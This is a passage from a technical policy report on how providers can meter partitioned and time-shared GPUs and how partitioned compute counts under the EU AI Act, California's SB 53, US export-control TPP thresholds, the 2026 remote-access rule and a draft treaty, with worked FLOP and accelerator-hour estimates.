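| One of four vGPUs, fixed share | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| One of four vGPUs, best effort | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| One of seven 1g.10gb partitions | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| One of four 1g.20gb partitions | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The four fixed shares add up to one GPU, but the four best-effort ceilings add up to four. The customers can't all reach those ceilings in the same hour, so a provider that reports them to a regulator should also report which physical chip each vGPU used. Otherwise, a regulator who adds up the reports will count the same chip's capacity more than once.

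The ceilings for partitions come from their SM counts. If the provider's billing system counted each partition as one-seventh of a chip, both ceilings would be 5.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is a safe upper bound for the 1g.10gb but too low for the 1g.20gb.

The estimates are less reliable for partitions than for whole GPUs, because the published utilisation figures come from large models on undivided chips. When Robroek and colleagues trained their smallest models on one-seventh partitions of an A100, each SM did four to six times as much work as when one model ran on the whole chip. If utilisation was 10% on the whole chip, it would have been roughly 43–55% on the partition. The ceiling for the partition is valid either way.

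For best-effort vGPUs, the error from not knowing a customer's share of the chip can be larger than the other errors. It can change the customer's figure by a factor of four, compared with a factor of two for 8-bit arithmetic and about 1.6 for the gap between 34% and 55% utilisation. With fixed shares and partitions, the share is known, so only the kinds of uncertainty that apply to a whole GPU remain.

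### Ruling a large run out, or in

A ceiling is most useful in reverse, as the smallest number of hours in which a customer could have performed a given number of operations. For 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s, the minimum and some estimates are:

| Assumption | H100-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit arithmetic at full peak speed | 1.4 million |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic at full peak speed | 2.8 million |
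| 16-bit arithmetic at 55% utilisation | 5.1 million |
| 16-bit arithmetic at 34% utilisation | 8.3 million |

A customer with fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours can't have performed 10²⁵ operations in dense arithmetic on those chips. The provider can establish this without telemetry or the customer's cooperation. A cut-off of 8.3 million hours would miss a customer that ran as efficiently as NVIDIA's benchmark and reached 10²⁵ operations in 5.1 million.

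Allocated hours can't prove that a customer crossed the threshold. A customer with 20 million H100-hours could have left the chips idle or trained dozens of smaller models. A theoretical estimate at 34% utilization doesn't prove it either, but it can help a provider decide which customers to ask first. Reliable readings of tensor activity could show that the chips performed more than 10²⁵ operations, but not that the operations went into one model. Showing that requires the model's architecture and token count, or other evidence that separates the customer's jobs.

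If the developer declares a total calculated from its model's architecture, the provider can check it against the hours by working out the utilisation the two figures imply. A declaration of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from 2 million H100-hours implies 126% of the dense 16-bit peak, so the developer must have used lower-precision arithmetic or other chips, or declared a wrong figure. A declaration of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP from 8 million hours implies 7%, and the provider could reasonably ask what else the chips were doing.

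This comparison catches only large discrepancies. Suppose a developer rents 7 million H100-hours and trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but declares 9.5 × 10²⁴. The true figure implies a utilisation of 44% and the false one 38%. Both are ordinary values for a large training run, so the provider couldn't tell from the hours alone that the model had crossed the EU threshold.

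## Can a training run be assembled from GPU partitions?

A bill that lists only sevenths of GPUs could still be for a large training run if the partitions can be combined. The provider can destroy several small partitions and create a larger one from the same hardware, or the customer can run one job across the small partitions. Resizing is an ordinary administrative task, and its main effect on metering is that records can stop showing what a partition was. Running one job across partitions works in a research prototype, but only on a single server and with small models, so it is not a practical way to carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

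### Making one large partition from several small ones

To turn an H100's seven small partitions back into a whole GPU, an administrator takes three steps:

1. Stop the programs on the partitions, or move them to another GPU.
2. Destroy the compute instances, then the GPU instances that contain them.
3. Create one large GPU instance with a compute instance inside it, or switch MIG off.

NVIDIA warns that the command to switch MIG off fails if any partitions still exist. For a training run, the choice between switching MIG off and using a single 7g.80gb partition matters a lot. That partition has all of the H100's SMs, but the GPU regains direct NVLink transfers to other GPUs only when MIG is off.

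Merging just some of the partitions can be harder, because the driver allows each profile only at certain positions on the chip. On an A100, a 2g.10gb partition can start at position 0, 2 or 4, according to NVIDIA's *Getting Started with MIG*. The administrator can replace free single-slice partitions at positions 0 and 1 with a 2g.10gb, but if the free ones are at positions 1 and 2, the administrator has to move another customer's work first.

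### Does a new layout need a reset?

AWS tells customers that any change to the partition layout requires a GPU reset. NVIDIA, however, advertises that administrators can reconfigure partitions dynamically, for example using seven partitions to answer users' requests by day and a single large one for training at night.

Most of the contradiction disappears if switching MIG mode on is treated separately from changing the partitions afterwards. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* states that an A100 needs a reset to switch MIG mode on, but not to change the partitions while it is on. GPUs from the H100's generation onwards don't need a reset for either.

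| | A100 | H100 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Switching MIG mode on | GPU reset | No reset |
| Creating or destroying partitions in MIG mode | No reset | No reset |
| After the server restarts | MIG mode still on, partitions gone | MIG mode off, partitions gone |

AWS's statement is therefore too strong for the hardware, but it fits the management software that AWS uses as its example. This software stops the GPU workloads on a server before it applies a new layout, and restarts the server if MIG mode has to change. The same AWS guide describes a newer Kubernetes driver that creates and destroys partitions as workloads request them, but this feature is still in alpha and off by default.

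The time it takes to change a GPU's partitions seems to depend more on the software than on the chip. Two studies timed this on A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (Lipe, Karia and colleagues, 2025) reports 4 seconds to destroy and recreate the partitions. *Flex-MIG* (Kim, Yeom and Kim, 2025) reports 100–120 seconds with NVIDIA's management software for Kubernetes, plus a few seconds each to save and reload a job.

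Switching on MIG mode can also interrupt telemetry, because any monitoring service using the GPU's driver, including DCGM, has to stop first. This is another innocent reason for a gap in the activity readings.

### How often would a provider change the layout?

Lipe and colleagues looked at whether frequent changes are worthwhile. They ran 500 simulations of one A100 over 24 hours, with job arrivals based on records from Alibaba's data centres. Some jobs trained models and others ran them. With larger partitions, some jobs sped up in proportion to the partition's size, some sped up by less, and some stopped speeding up beyond a certain size.

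A scheduler took the job with the earliest deadline and put it on the slowest partition that could finish it in time. A separate program, trained by reinforcement learning, could switch between 12 layouts whenever a job arrived or finished, and lost 4 seconds each time. The researchers scored each method on energy (E) and average lateness (T):

score = (a · E + T) ÷ (a + 1)

They chose *a* so that lateness counted about twice as much as energy. Lower scores are better:

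| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole GPU, no partitions | 8.56 |
| One fixed layout | 3.97 |
| One layout by day, another by night | 3.68 |
| Layout changes at any time | 2.82 |

Lipe and colleagues report that flexible layouts improve on the other three methods by 68%, 31% and 26%. The improvements calculated from the scores in the table are slightly smaller, at 67%, 29% and 23%. More than half of the drop from 8.56 comes from partitioning the GPU at all, and resizing the partitions adds a smaller gain.

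The simulation covers one GPU and assumes that the scheduler knows in advance how each job responds to a bigger partition. The gain would probably shrink if each change took two minutes instead of four seconds. But the result gives providers a reason to change layouts many times a day, especially between 5:00 and 17:00, when the simulated GPU was busiest. Lipe and colleagues considered this hard in practice because the necessary Kubernetes software was then only a proposal. The alpha driver now provides a version of it.

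### A record that survives a new layout

When partitions change often, any record that identifies them by a fixed name can become inaccurate. In one of NVIDIA's examples for the A100, GPU instance 1 on GPU 0 is a 3g.20gb partition with 42 SMs. In the next example, after the layout changes, GPU instance 1 on the same GPU is a 4g.20gb partition with 56 SMs. A provider that looked up the size of "GPU 0, instance 1" once and applied it to the whole month could be wrong by a third.

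Counting partitions without their sizes is worse. Suppose that a provider follows NVIDIA's suggestion on an H100, with seven 1g.10gb partitions for 12 hours of the day and one 7g.80gb for 12 hours at night:

| | Partition-hours | SMs in use | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 84 | 112 | 10.2 |
| Night | 12 | 132 | 12.0 |
| Total | 96 | | 22.2 |

Dividing the 96 partition-hours by seven gives 13.7 accelerator-hours, which is 38% too low. For the customer who trains at night, the same method gives 1.7 accelerator-hours instead of 12. A list of partition types that doesn't identify the chip can also lead to an overcount, because the seven small partitions and the large one look like two GPUs when there was only one.

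The provider can avoid these errors by recording the physical GPU, the number of SMs, the customer, and the start and end times, with a new entry whenever someone creates or destroys a partition. It can then add up the SM-hours and divide by 132 to get GPU-hours, however the GPU was partitioned. Hourly snapshots could miss a partition entirely if a change takes only 4 seconds, because someone could create and destroy it between two snapshots.

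Much of this information is already available. According to Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)*, the newer driver publishes each partition's profile, memory and number of multiprocessors, and a unique identifier for the GPU it belongs to. But if an administrator creates partitions by hand after the driver has started, the driver doesn't discover them until one of its components restarts, so a provider that relied on the driver's list alone could miss them.

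### Why partitions don't normally work together

If the customer keeps the small partitions and runs one job across them, the partitions have to exchange data. In the simplest kind of distributed training, each GPU has its own copy of the model and processes different data. After every step, the GPUs combine the parameter adjustments they have computed so that the copies stay identical. When a model is too large for one GPU, developers divide it among several, which must also pass intermediate results to each other within each step.

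Training programs usually leave these exchanges to the NCCL library. According to its release notes (NVIDIA, 2026), NCCL provides operations such as AllReduce, which combines values from all the GPUs and gives each one the result. It works within and between servers and adapts to the available connections. The fastest connections usually allow *peer-to-peer* transfer, in which one GPU reads or writes another's memory without copying the data through the server's main memory.

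NVIDIA doesn't support NCCL with MIG. With driver release R570, it supports peer-to-peer transfer between partitions of the same GPU, but not between partitions of different GPUs or between a partition and a whole GPU. *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, a guide from RAPIDS, which makes data-processing software for GPUs, attributes the restrictions to the protection that keeps partitions separate. The isolation that lets a provider rent one GPU to several customers therefore also makes it harder for a customer to combine partitions.

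Kim and colleagues found that NCCL identifies each GPU by its hardware address in the server, which causes a further problem. Partitions of the same GPU share one address, so NCCL treats two of them as the same device listed twice and stops. NVIDIA's more recent release notes, *NCCL Release 2.31.2*, don't list MIG support as a new feature.

Partitions can still exchange data by some slower routes. A network card can read a partition's memory directly, and a reply in *A100 MIG inter-instance communication*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, suggests using this for distributed training. The reply also notes that all the data would have to leave the GPU and cross the network, which is much less efficient than using a larger partition or switching MIG off.

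Putting the partitions in one virtual machine doesn't solve the problem either. A provider can attach several MIG-backed vGPUs to the same machine, even from different physical GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Multi-vGPU and P2P* lists training as one use. But direct transfers work only between time-sliced vGPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Peer-To-Peer (P2P) CUDA Transfers*.

NVIDIA has run one program across two halves of a Blackwell GPU, using a general message-passing system instead of NCCL. The program was a physics calculation on a four-dimensional grid. Each half needed only the other's points along their shared boundary, equal to about 3% of its own points. With the GPU limited to 400 watts, the divided version ran up to 2.25 times as fast as the undivided one, because it saved the power needed to move data between the halves. At higher power limits it was slightly slower in several cases, and NVIDIA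 doesn't recommend the method. Training is less suited to this approach, because the partitions would have to exchange adjustments for all of the model's parameters.

NVIDIA's newer MLOPart feature splits a B200 or B300 into two devices that keep their direct connections, each with 70 of the chip's 148 SMs. NVIDIA classes it as part of MPS, not MIG. MPS is mainly for programs that belong to the same user, so a customer would probably use MLOPart on a GPU it had already rented whole. This wouldn't change the bill, but software that counts devices could report 16 GPUs on a server with eight.

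### How Flex-MIG joins partitions

Kim and colleagues built Flex-MIG to reduce waste in shared clusters. A job that needs five slices of an A100, for instance, has to take all seven because no partition of that size is available. With Flex-MIG, the job uses five small partitions instead.

The system divides every A100 permanently into seven single-slice partitions, six with 5 gigabytes of memory and one with 10. The researchers changed two parts of NCCL. When the workers in a job first exchange information, each now also sends its partition's unique identifier, so NCCL no longer treats two partitions as one. When NCCL maps the server's hardware, it now adds a suffix to any repeated address so that each partition appears separately. The partitions exchange data through a shared area of the server's main memory.

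The test server had two A100 cards with 40 gigabytes of memory each. The jobs trained or ran small image and language models, such as ResNet-50 and BERT-Base, on up to eight partitions. Most of the results come from a simulator, which the researchers calibrated against real runs because it at first underestimated the time to finish a set of jobs by about 14%.

In the training-only tests, jobs took about 4% longer to run on average than on a single partition of the right size, and never more than 10% longer. But they waited 11% less time to start than in a system that resized partitions on demand. Kim and colleagues report that Flex-MIG finished whole sets of jobs up to 17% sooner. The benefit came from filling gaps in the schedule.

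The tests suggest that larger models would do worse. Spreading a job evenly over both GPUs worked better than concentrating it on one, because a GPU's partitions share its connection to the server and can saturate it. The penalty compared with a single larger partition also grew with model size. Kim and colleagues explicitly exclude large language models and long pre-training runs from their scope. The largest Llama 3.1 model is more than 3,000 times the size of BERT-Base, which has about 110 million parameters.

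Flex-MIG also shows why a usage record should include the number of SMs as well as the chip. A job on six partitions, three on each of two A100s, uses 84 SMs, or 78% of one GPU's total. A provider that counted physical GPUs would record two.

### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on partitions

On whole H100s at 34% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 83 million accelerator-hours, or 38,000 chips running for 90 days. The table shows how many partitions would do the same work if each SM were as productive as on a whole chip, an assumption that overstates the partitions' productivity.

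| Product | Number needed for 90 days | Physical H100s | Memory in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole H100 | 38,000 | 38,000 | 80 GB |
| 3g.40gb | 84,000 | 42,000 | 40 GB |
| 1g.20gb | 194,000 | 49,000 | 20 GB |
| 1g.10gb | 316,000 | 45,000 | 10 GB |

With the smallest partitions, the developer needs 18% more chips than with whole GPUs, because the seven partitions that fit on an H100 don't use all of its SMs.

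Memory is the next difficulty. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its latest adjustment, and 12 for values that the software uses to update it. A 405-billion-parameter model needs about 6.5 terabytes, before counting any intermediate results. One copy would occupy at least 650 of the smallest partitions, which would take 93 H100s, compared with 81 if the GPUs were not partitioned.

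Those 650 partitions would have to exchange data continually over much slower connections. NVIDIA's product page gives the H100's NVLink speed as 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 for PCIe, the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server. Without NVLink, seven partitions would share the PCIe connection, leaving each about 18 gigabytes per second. Per SM, this is about a sixth of NVLink's speed. Real utilisation would therefore probably be far below 34%, and the developer would need more partitions than the table shows. Flex-MIG's changes to NCCL also cover only communication within one server, and a server with eight H100s has just 56 of these partitions.

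Training methods that exchange data less often would ease the problem, but each group of partitions would still need enough memory for a copy of the model. Partitions are therefore impractical for a run of this size, and a developer that could pay for 45,000 partitioned H100s would do better to rent 38,000 whole ones.

The only obvious reason to use partitions anyway is concealment, which would work only if the provider ignored them. If usage is recorded by SMs, the partitions add up to the same 83 million accelerator-hours as the whole chips. A provider can also rule out customers who rented too few partitions. Even at peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 54,000 of the smallest partitions, so a customer with fewer can't have done it on those partitions in that time.

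### Smaller runs and fine-tuning

The conclusion is different for jobs that fit on one server. Eight H100s divided into 56 of the smallest partitions could perform about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days at 34% utilisation. Their combined 560 gigabytes could hold the weights, gradients and optimiser states for a model of up to 35 billion parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter. The practical limit is lower because intermediate results also need memory. If Flex-MIG's method works on H100s, which Kim and colleagues didn't test, a developer could plausibly pass a threshold of 10²² FLOP this way. The same server would take about 17 months to reach 10²³ FLOP. Reaching it in 90 days would take six servers, and the partitions would have to communicate over the network.

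Fine-tuning often needs only one partition. Training a model with a billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits in one 1g.20gb partition. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about ten days at 34% utilisation. Lipe and colleagues cite measurements in which fine-tuning jobs ran up to 55% faster overall on partitions than on the whole GPU and used 42% less energy. A customer may therefore have good reasons to fine-tune on partitions that are unrelated to avoiding a threshold. If a rule applied to fine-tuning regardless of the amount of compute, a provider that left partitions out of its records would miss this work.

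Generating synthetic data also suits partitions, because each one can run its own copy of a small model without communicating with the others. A model with 3.8 billion parameters takes 7.6 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so it fits in a 1g.10gb partition. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 24 such partitions could do in 90 days at 34% utilisation, though text generation usually achieves lower utilisation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this computation counts towards a new model's cumulative total if the developer trains that model on the data and keeps the data private. The small model would have to generate about 130 trillion tokens to contribute even a tenth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

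## What units do laws and proposals use, and how would each count part of a GPU?

A provider that records each partition's SMs and hours can calculate how much computing it supplied, but whether that figure matters legally depends on the unit the law uses. Laws and proposals use four kinds of unit: the operations that went into one model, the speed of a cluster, the rated performance of chips, and the hours or operations supplied to one customer. As of December 2026, EU and Californian law use operations per model, and US export controls use chip performance. The other two units appear only in proposals and in a US order that is no longer in force.

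### Operations per model

The EU AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, added up over a model's training. The company that develops the model must count them and notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. A cloud company that only rents out the chips has no duty to count under this rule.

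California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Developers above the threshold must publish information about each new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

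The EU Act defines its unit as an operation on floating-point numbers, while California also counts operations on integers (whole numbers). Any training done in integer arithmetic would therefore count in California but not, on a literal reading, in the EU. This makes little difference for most current training runs.

These laws count operations, so they need no special rule for partitions. An operation counts once whether it ran on a whole H100, on a seventh of one or during a 2-millisecond time slice, and whether the developer owned or rented the chip. The best argument for this unit is that nobody can lower the total by dividing the hardware differently. Its weakness is that only the developer can calculate the total directly. The total also leaves out the computation a finished model does while answering users, which developers can now increase to improve its answers.

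Partitions are more likely to matter when a customer modifies someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, so the smallest relevant modification would be about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The earlier example of fine-tuning on one partition used 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of that. SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold applies to the compute the developer itself used, so a small fine-tuning job on a very large model wouldn't make the customer a frontier developer.

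### Operations per second in a cluster

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports on large computing clusters as well as large models. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, a cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, were networked at over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. Companies that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

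The order didn't specify a number format or exclude sparsity. The number of H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second therefore depends on which peak speed the company uses:

- about 101,000 in dense 16-bit arithmetic
- about 51,000 in dense 8-bit arithmetic
- about 25,000 in sparse 8-bit arithmetic

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would have required companies to report quarterly. The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but excluded sparsity, and it raised the network requirement to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS appears never to have adopted the proposal.

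Dividing the GPUs would not have changed these reports, because the theoretical maximum is a property of the hardware. A provider that cut 101,000 H100s into 707,000 partitions would have reported the same cluster as one that rented them out whole. The order left unclear whether renting counts as possession. If it does not, the provider's customers would not have appeared in the reports, even if one of them had rented the entire cluster.

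A cluster rule is fairly easy to check, since an inspector can count machines and read their specifications. Unlike a training threshold, it also covers computation used to run finished models for users, though a cluster can exceed the rule's limit even when idle.

### Total processing performance

US export controls rate individual chips by *total processing performance* (TPP). The formula multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing:

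TPP = peak speed × bit length

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed on dense arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the number format. The chip's rating is the highest result across formats. The H100 gets 989 × 16 = 15,824 with 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 with 8-bit arithmetic. These are almost the same because halving the bit length doubles the speed. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity that made the H100 count under the executive order vary fourfold.

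A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is subject to control whatever its size. TPP also helps determine how BIS reviews export applications. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to export certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS, 2026). These chips, such as NVIDIA's H200, have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The rule's text in the Federal Register says the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

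TPP covers all the processing units on the chip, so a data centre can't turn an H100 into seven chips below the 4,800 threshold by switching on MIG. Based on its share of the SMs, a 1g.10gb partition of an H100 would have a TPP of about 1,900 if it were a separate chip.

Adding up the TPP of many chips gives a measure of capacity. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 and never enforced, did this for shipments. According to JD Supra, one of its exceptions required a buyer whose shipment exceeded 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s) to send BIS a certificate before the export. The certificate included a promise not to transfer the chips outside certain countries, including by renting them out as infrastructure as a service.

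### The 2026 rule on remote access

US law on renting chips has changed recently. Avellar and Grunewald wrote that, as of July 2026, the export regulations did not directly regulate cloud access. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that the regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

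BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Under this rule, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if the data centre's customers have an ultimate parent headquartered in one of those places.

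"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule also covers indirect access through an intermediary and chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a foreign data centre starts supplying a restricted customer with more than the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

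In practice the data centre has to do the counting, because it knows which customers use which chips. The exporter has to ask about those customers and record the answers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that before going ahead.

Counting TPP isn't always enough to apply the BIS rule, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. A data centre may therefore need to know what a customer is running as well as how many chips it has. It may also need to know who the customer is training models for. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train models for restricted companies.

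The rule's effect on older contracts is in dispute. In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not expressly include rented computing. BIS now says that wording always covered rented computing, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier arrangements contestable.

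### Where 12 million TPP lies

A threshold of 12 million TPP equals 758 H100s, or 333 B200s at about 36,000 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's rounder figure of about 750 H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic, the old cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second was over 130 times as high as 12 million TPP.

TPP measures speed, so on its face a customer passes the threshold as soon as it has access to enough chips, whether for an hour or a year. At 34% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, a fifth of the EU threshold for one model. The US rule can therefore apply to customers who are far below a training threshold. This fits BIS's stated aim of restricting computing power that could train or run advanced models.

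Critics of cloud controls doubt that individual renters have enough chips to matter. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a review of the arguments on both sides, gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly had remote access to about 2,300 NVIDIA Blackwell chips in Indonesia. According to Tan, critics argue that these are enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude fewer than INF Tech would need to train new ones.

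That seems too dismissive. If the chips were B200s, they had a combined TPP of about 83 million, seven times the new threshold. They would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 34% of a dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s each, enough to pass the EU threshold. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, INF Tech would need about seven times as many chips or seven times as long.

### How much TPP does a partition give access to?

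It isn't obvious how to apply the 12 million threshold to partitions, because TPP rates a whole chip but the rule concerns the computing power a customer can access. A data centre could count the full TPP of every chip on which the customer has a partition, or only the customer's share of the SMs.

Suppose a restricted customer rents all seven 1g.10gb partitions on each of 800 H100s. Counting whole chips gives a combined TPP of 12.7 million, which is over the threshold. Counting only the partitions, which contain 112 of each chip's 132 SMs, gives 10.7 million, which is under it. The two methods give different answers for any customer with 759 to 893 H100s partitioned this way.

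The whole-chip method makes sense here, because nobody else can use the remaining SMs while the seven partitions exist, and the provider could merge the partitions into a whole GPU at any time. It makes less sense if the customer has only one partition on each chip. Then 759 partitions would pass the threshold, although together they have only as many SMs as 92 H100s and other customers are using the other partitions.

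For time-sliced GPUs, the amount of TPP counted should depend on the scheduler. A cautious data centre operator would count a quarter of the chip's TPP for a fixed quarter share, but the full TPP under best-effort scheduling, which doesn't cap a customer's share. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for companies to raise. Adding a sentence to the rule on how to count shared chips would remove the uncertainty. The simplest safe version would count the largest share of each chip that the customer could use without a change to the rental.

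### H100-equivalents

An *H100-equivalent* is the amount of any chip that has the same rated performance as one H100. Measured by TPP, a B200 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is easier to picture than a TPP of several million, but it gives the same information and also leaves out memory and network speed.

In 2025, Aaron Scher and others published a draft treaty intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI prematurely. It would cover any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents if the chips are in the same place or connected to work together. Governments would have to know where these chips are and keep them in facilities that inspectors can monitor. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

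The draft adds up the ratings of physical chips, so partitions don't change the total. The limit of sixteen H100s equals two ordinary servers, so practically every commercial GPU data centre would exceed it. Whether the duty applies to rented chips would therefore depend on the size of the provider's site, and each customer's share would matter only for the training limits.

A counting mistake matters more when the limit is as low as 16. Management software can show three H100s, each divided into sevenths, as 21 GPUs. An official who counted each of these as a full H100 would wrongly conclude that the three chips exceeded the limit.

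### Hours and operations per customer

The remaining proposals count use by customer, as cloud providers already do in their accounts. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that closer checks could apply to anyone who uses more than a certain number of GPU-hours in a quarter, but don't propose a number. They recommend reviewing the threshold periodically or tying it to a known quantity, such as the amount of compute manufacturers produce each year. Otherwise the rule would apply to more and more customers as the industry grows.

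The same number of GPU-hours can represent different amounts of computing. An hour on a B200 supplies over twice as much as an hour on an H100, and an hour on a 1g.10gb partition supplies about an eighth as much. A rule that counted GPU-hours without a list of chip types and a method for counting partitions would treat these three hours as equal.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that if BIS limited how much computing foreign cloud companies could sell to certain customers, those companies would report each customer's total FLOP twice a year, subject to an audit. For a cap on what a provider may supply, they consider the relevant quantity to be the computing power available to a customer at a given moment. They also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of compute. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary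 customers would miss such uses, whatever the unit.

SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to check a customer's identity and business purpose when the customer used enough computing resources to train a model covered by the bill. This duty would have applied whether or not the customer was training anything. For partitions, "enough to train" is harder to judge than a number of hours, because 300,000 small partitions have enough arithmetic capacity for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but can't realistically carry it out.

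The same bill also set a cost threshold, covering a model only if its training had cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A cost threshold counts part of a GPU by its rental price, but providers set prices for commercial reasons, and a seventh of a GPU may not cost a seventh as much as a whole one.

### US proposals without a minimum amount

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US providers of infrastructure as a service verify the identity of their foreign customers. Unusually, the proposal's definition of these services explicitly included virtualised services that split one physical machine between several users, as well as machines dedicated to a single customer. The duty would have applied regardless of how much computing a customer rented, so providers would have had to verify even a foreign customer renting one partition.

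A second part of the proposal would have required providers to report what they knew of any transaction in which a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Under an interim test in Executive Order 14110, this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that also met the speed and network criteria. The identity checks go back to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, but the training reports came from Executive Order 14110, which he revoked in 2025. The department appears never to have issued a final rule for either part.

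The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled hardware, including the power to require licences and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS would decide when rented computing poses a serious enough risk to need a licence, so it could set a minimum in TPP, accelerator-hours or FLOP, or set no minimum.

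The bill would reach further than the November rule, which applies only when someone exports or transfers a chip. Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, and that the bill would cover access to data centres in the United States as well as abroad. Its coverage of rented computing may depend on its definitions. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

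In late November, the Remote Access Security Act had still passed only the House, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three other chip bills to the annual defence bill.

### Seventy partitions for a month

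Suppose a customer rents 70 of the smallest partitions, seven on each of ten H100s, for a 30-day month. The partitions have 1,120 of the ten chips' 1,320 SMs, or 85%. The rental counts as 6,109 accelerator-hours if measured by its share of SMs, compared with 7,200 for ten whole H100s. At 34% utilisation, the customer performs about 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Rule or proposal | What it would see | Customer's figure | Threshold |
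|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | operations in one model | at most 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP at 34% | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | operations in one model | at most 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP at 34% | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Executive Order 14110, cluster reports | the provider's whole cluster | none, because the customer doesn't appear | 10²⁰ operations per second |
| US remote access rule, for a restricted customer | ten GPUs, or a fraction of them | 158,000 TPP, or 134,000 by SMs | 12 million TPP |
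| Draft treaty, chip monitoring | ten GPUs, plus any others on the site | 10 H100-equivalents | more than 16 |
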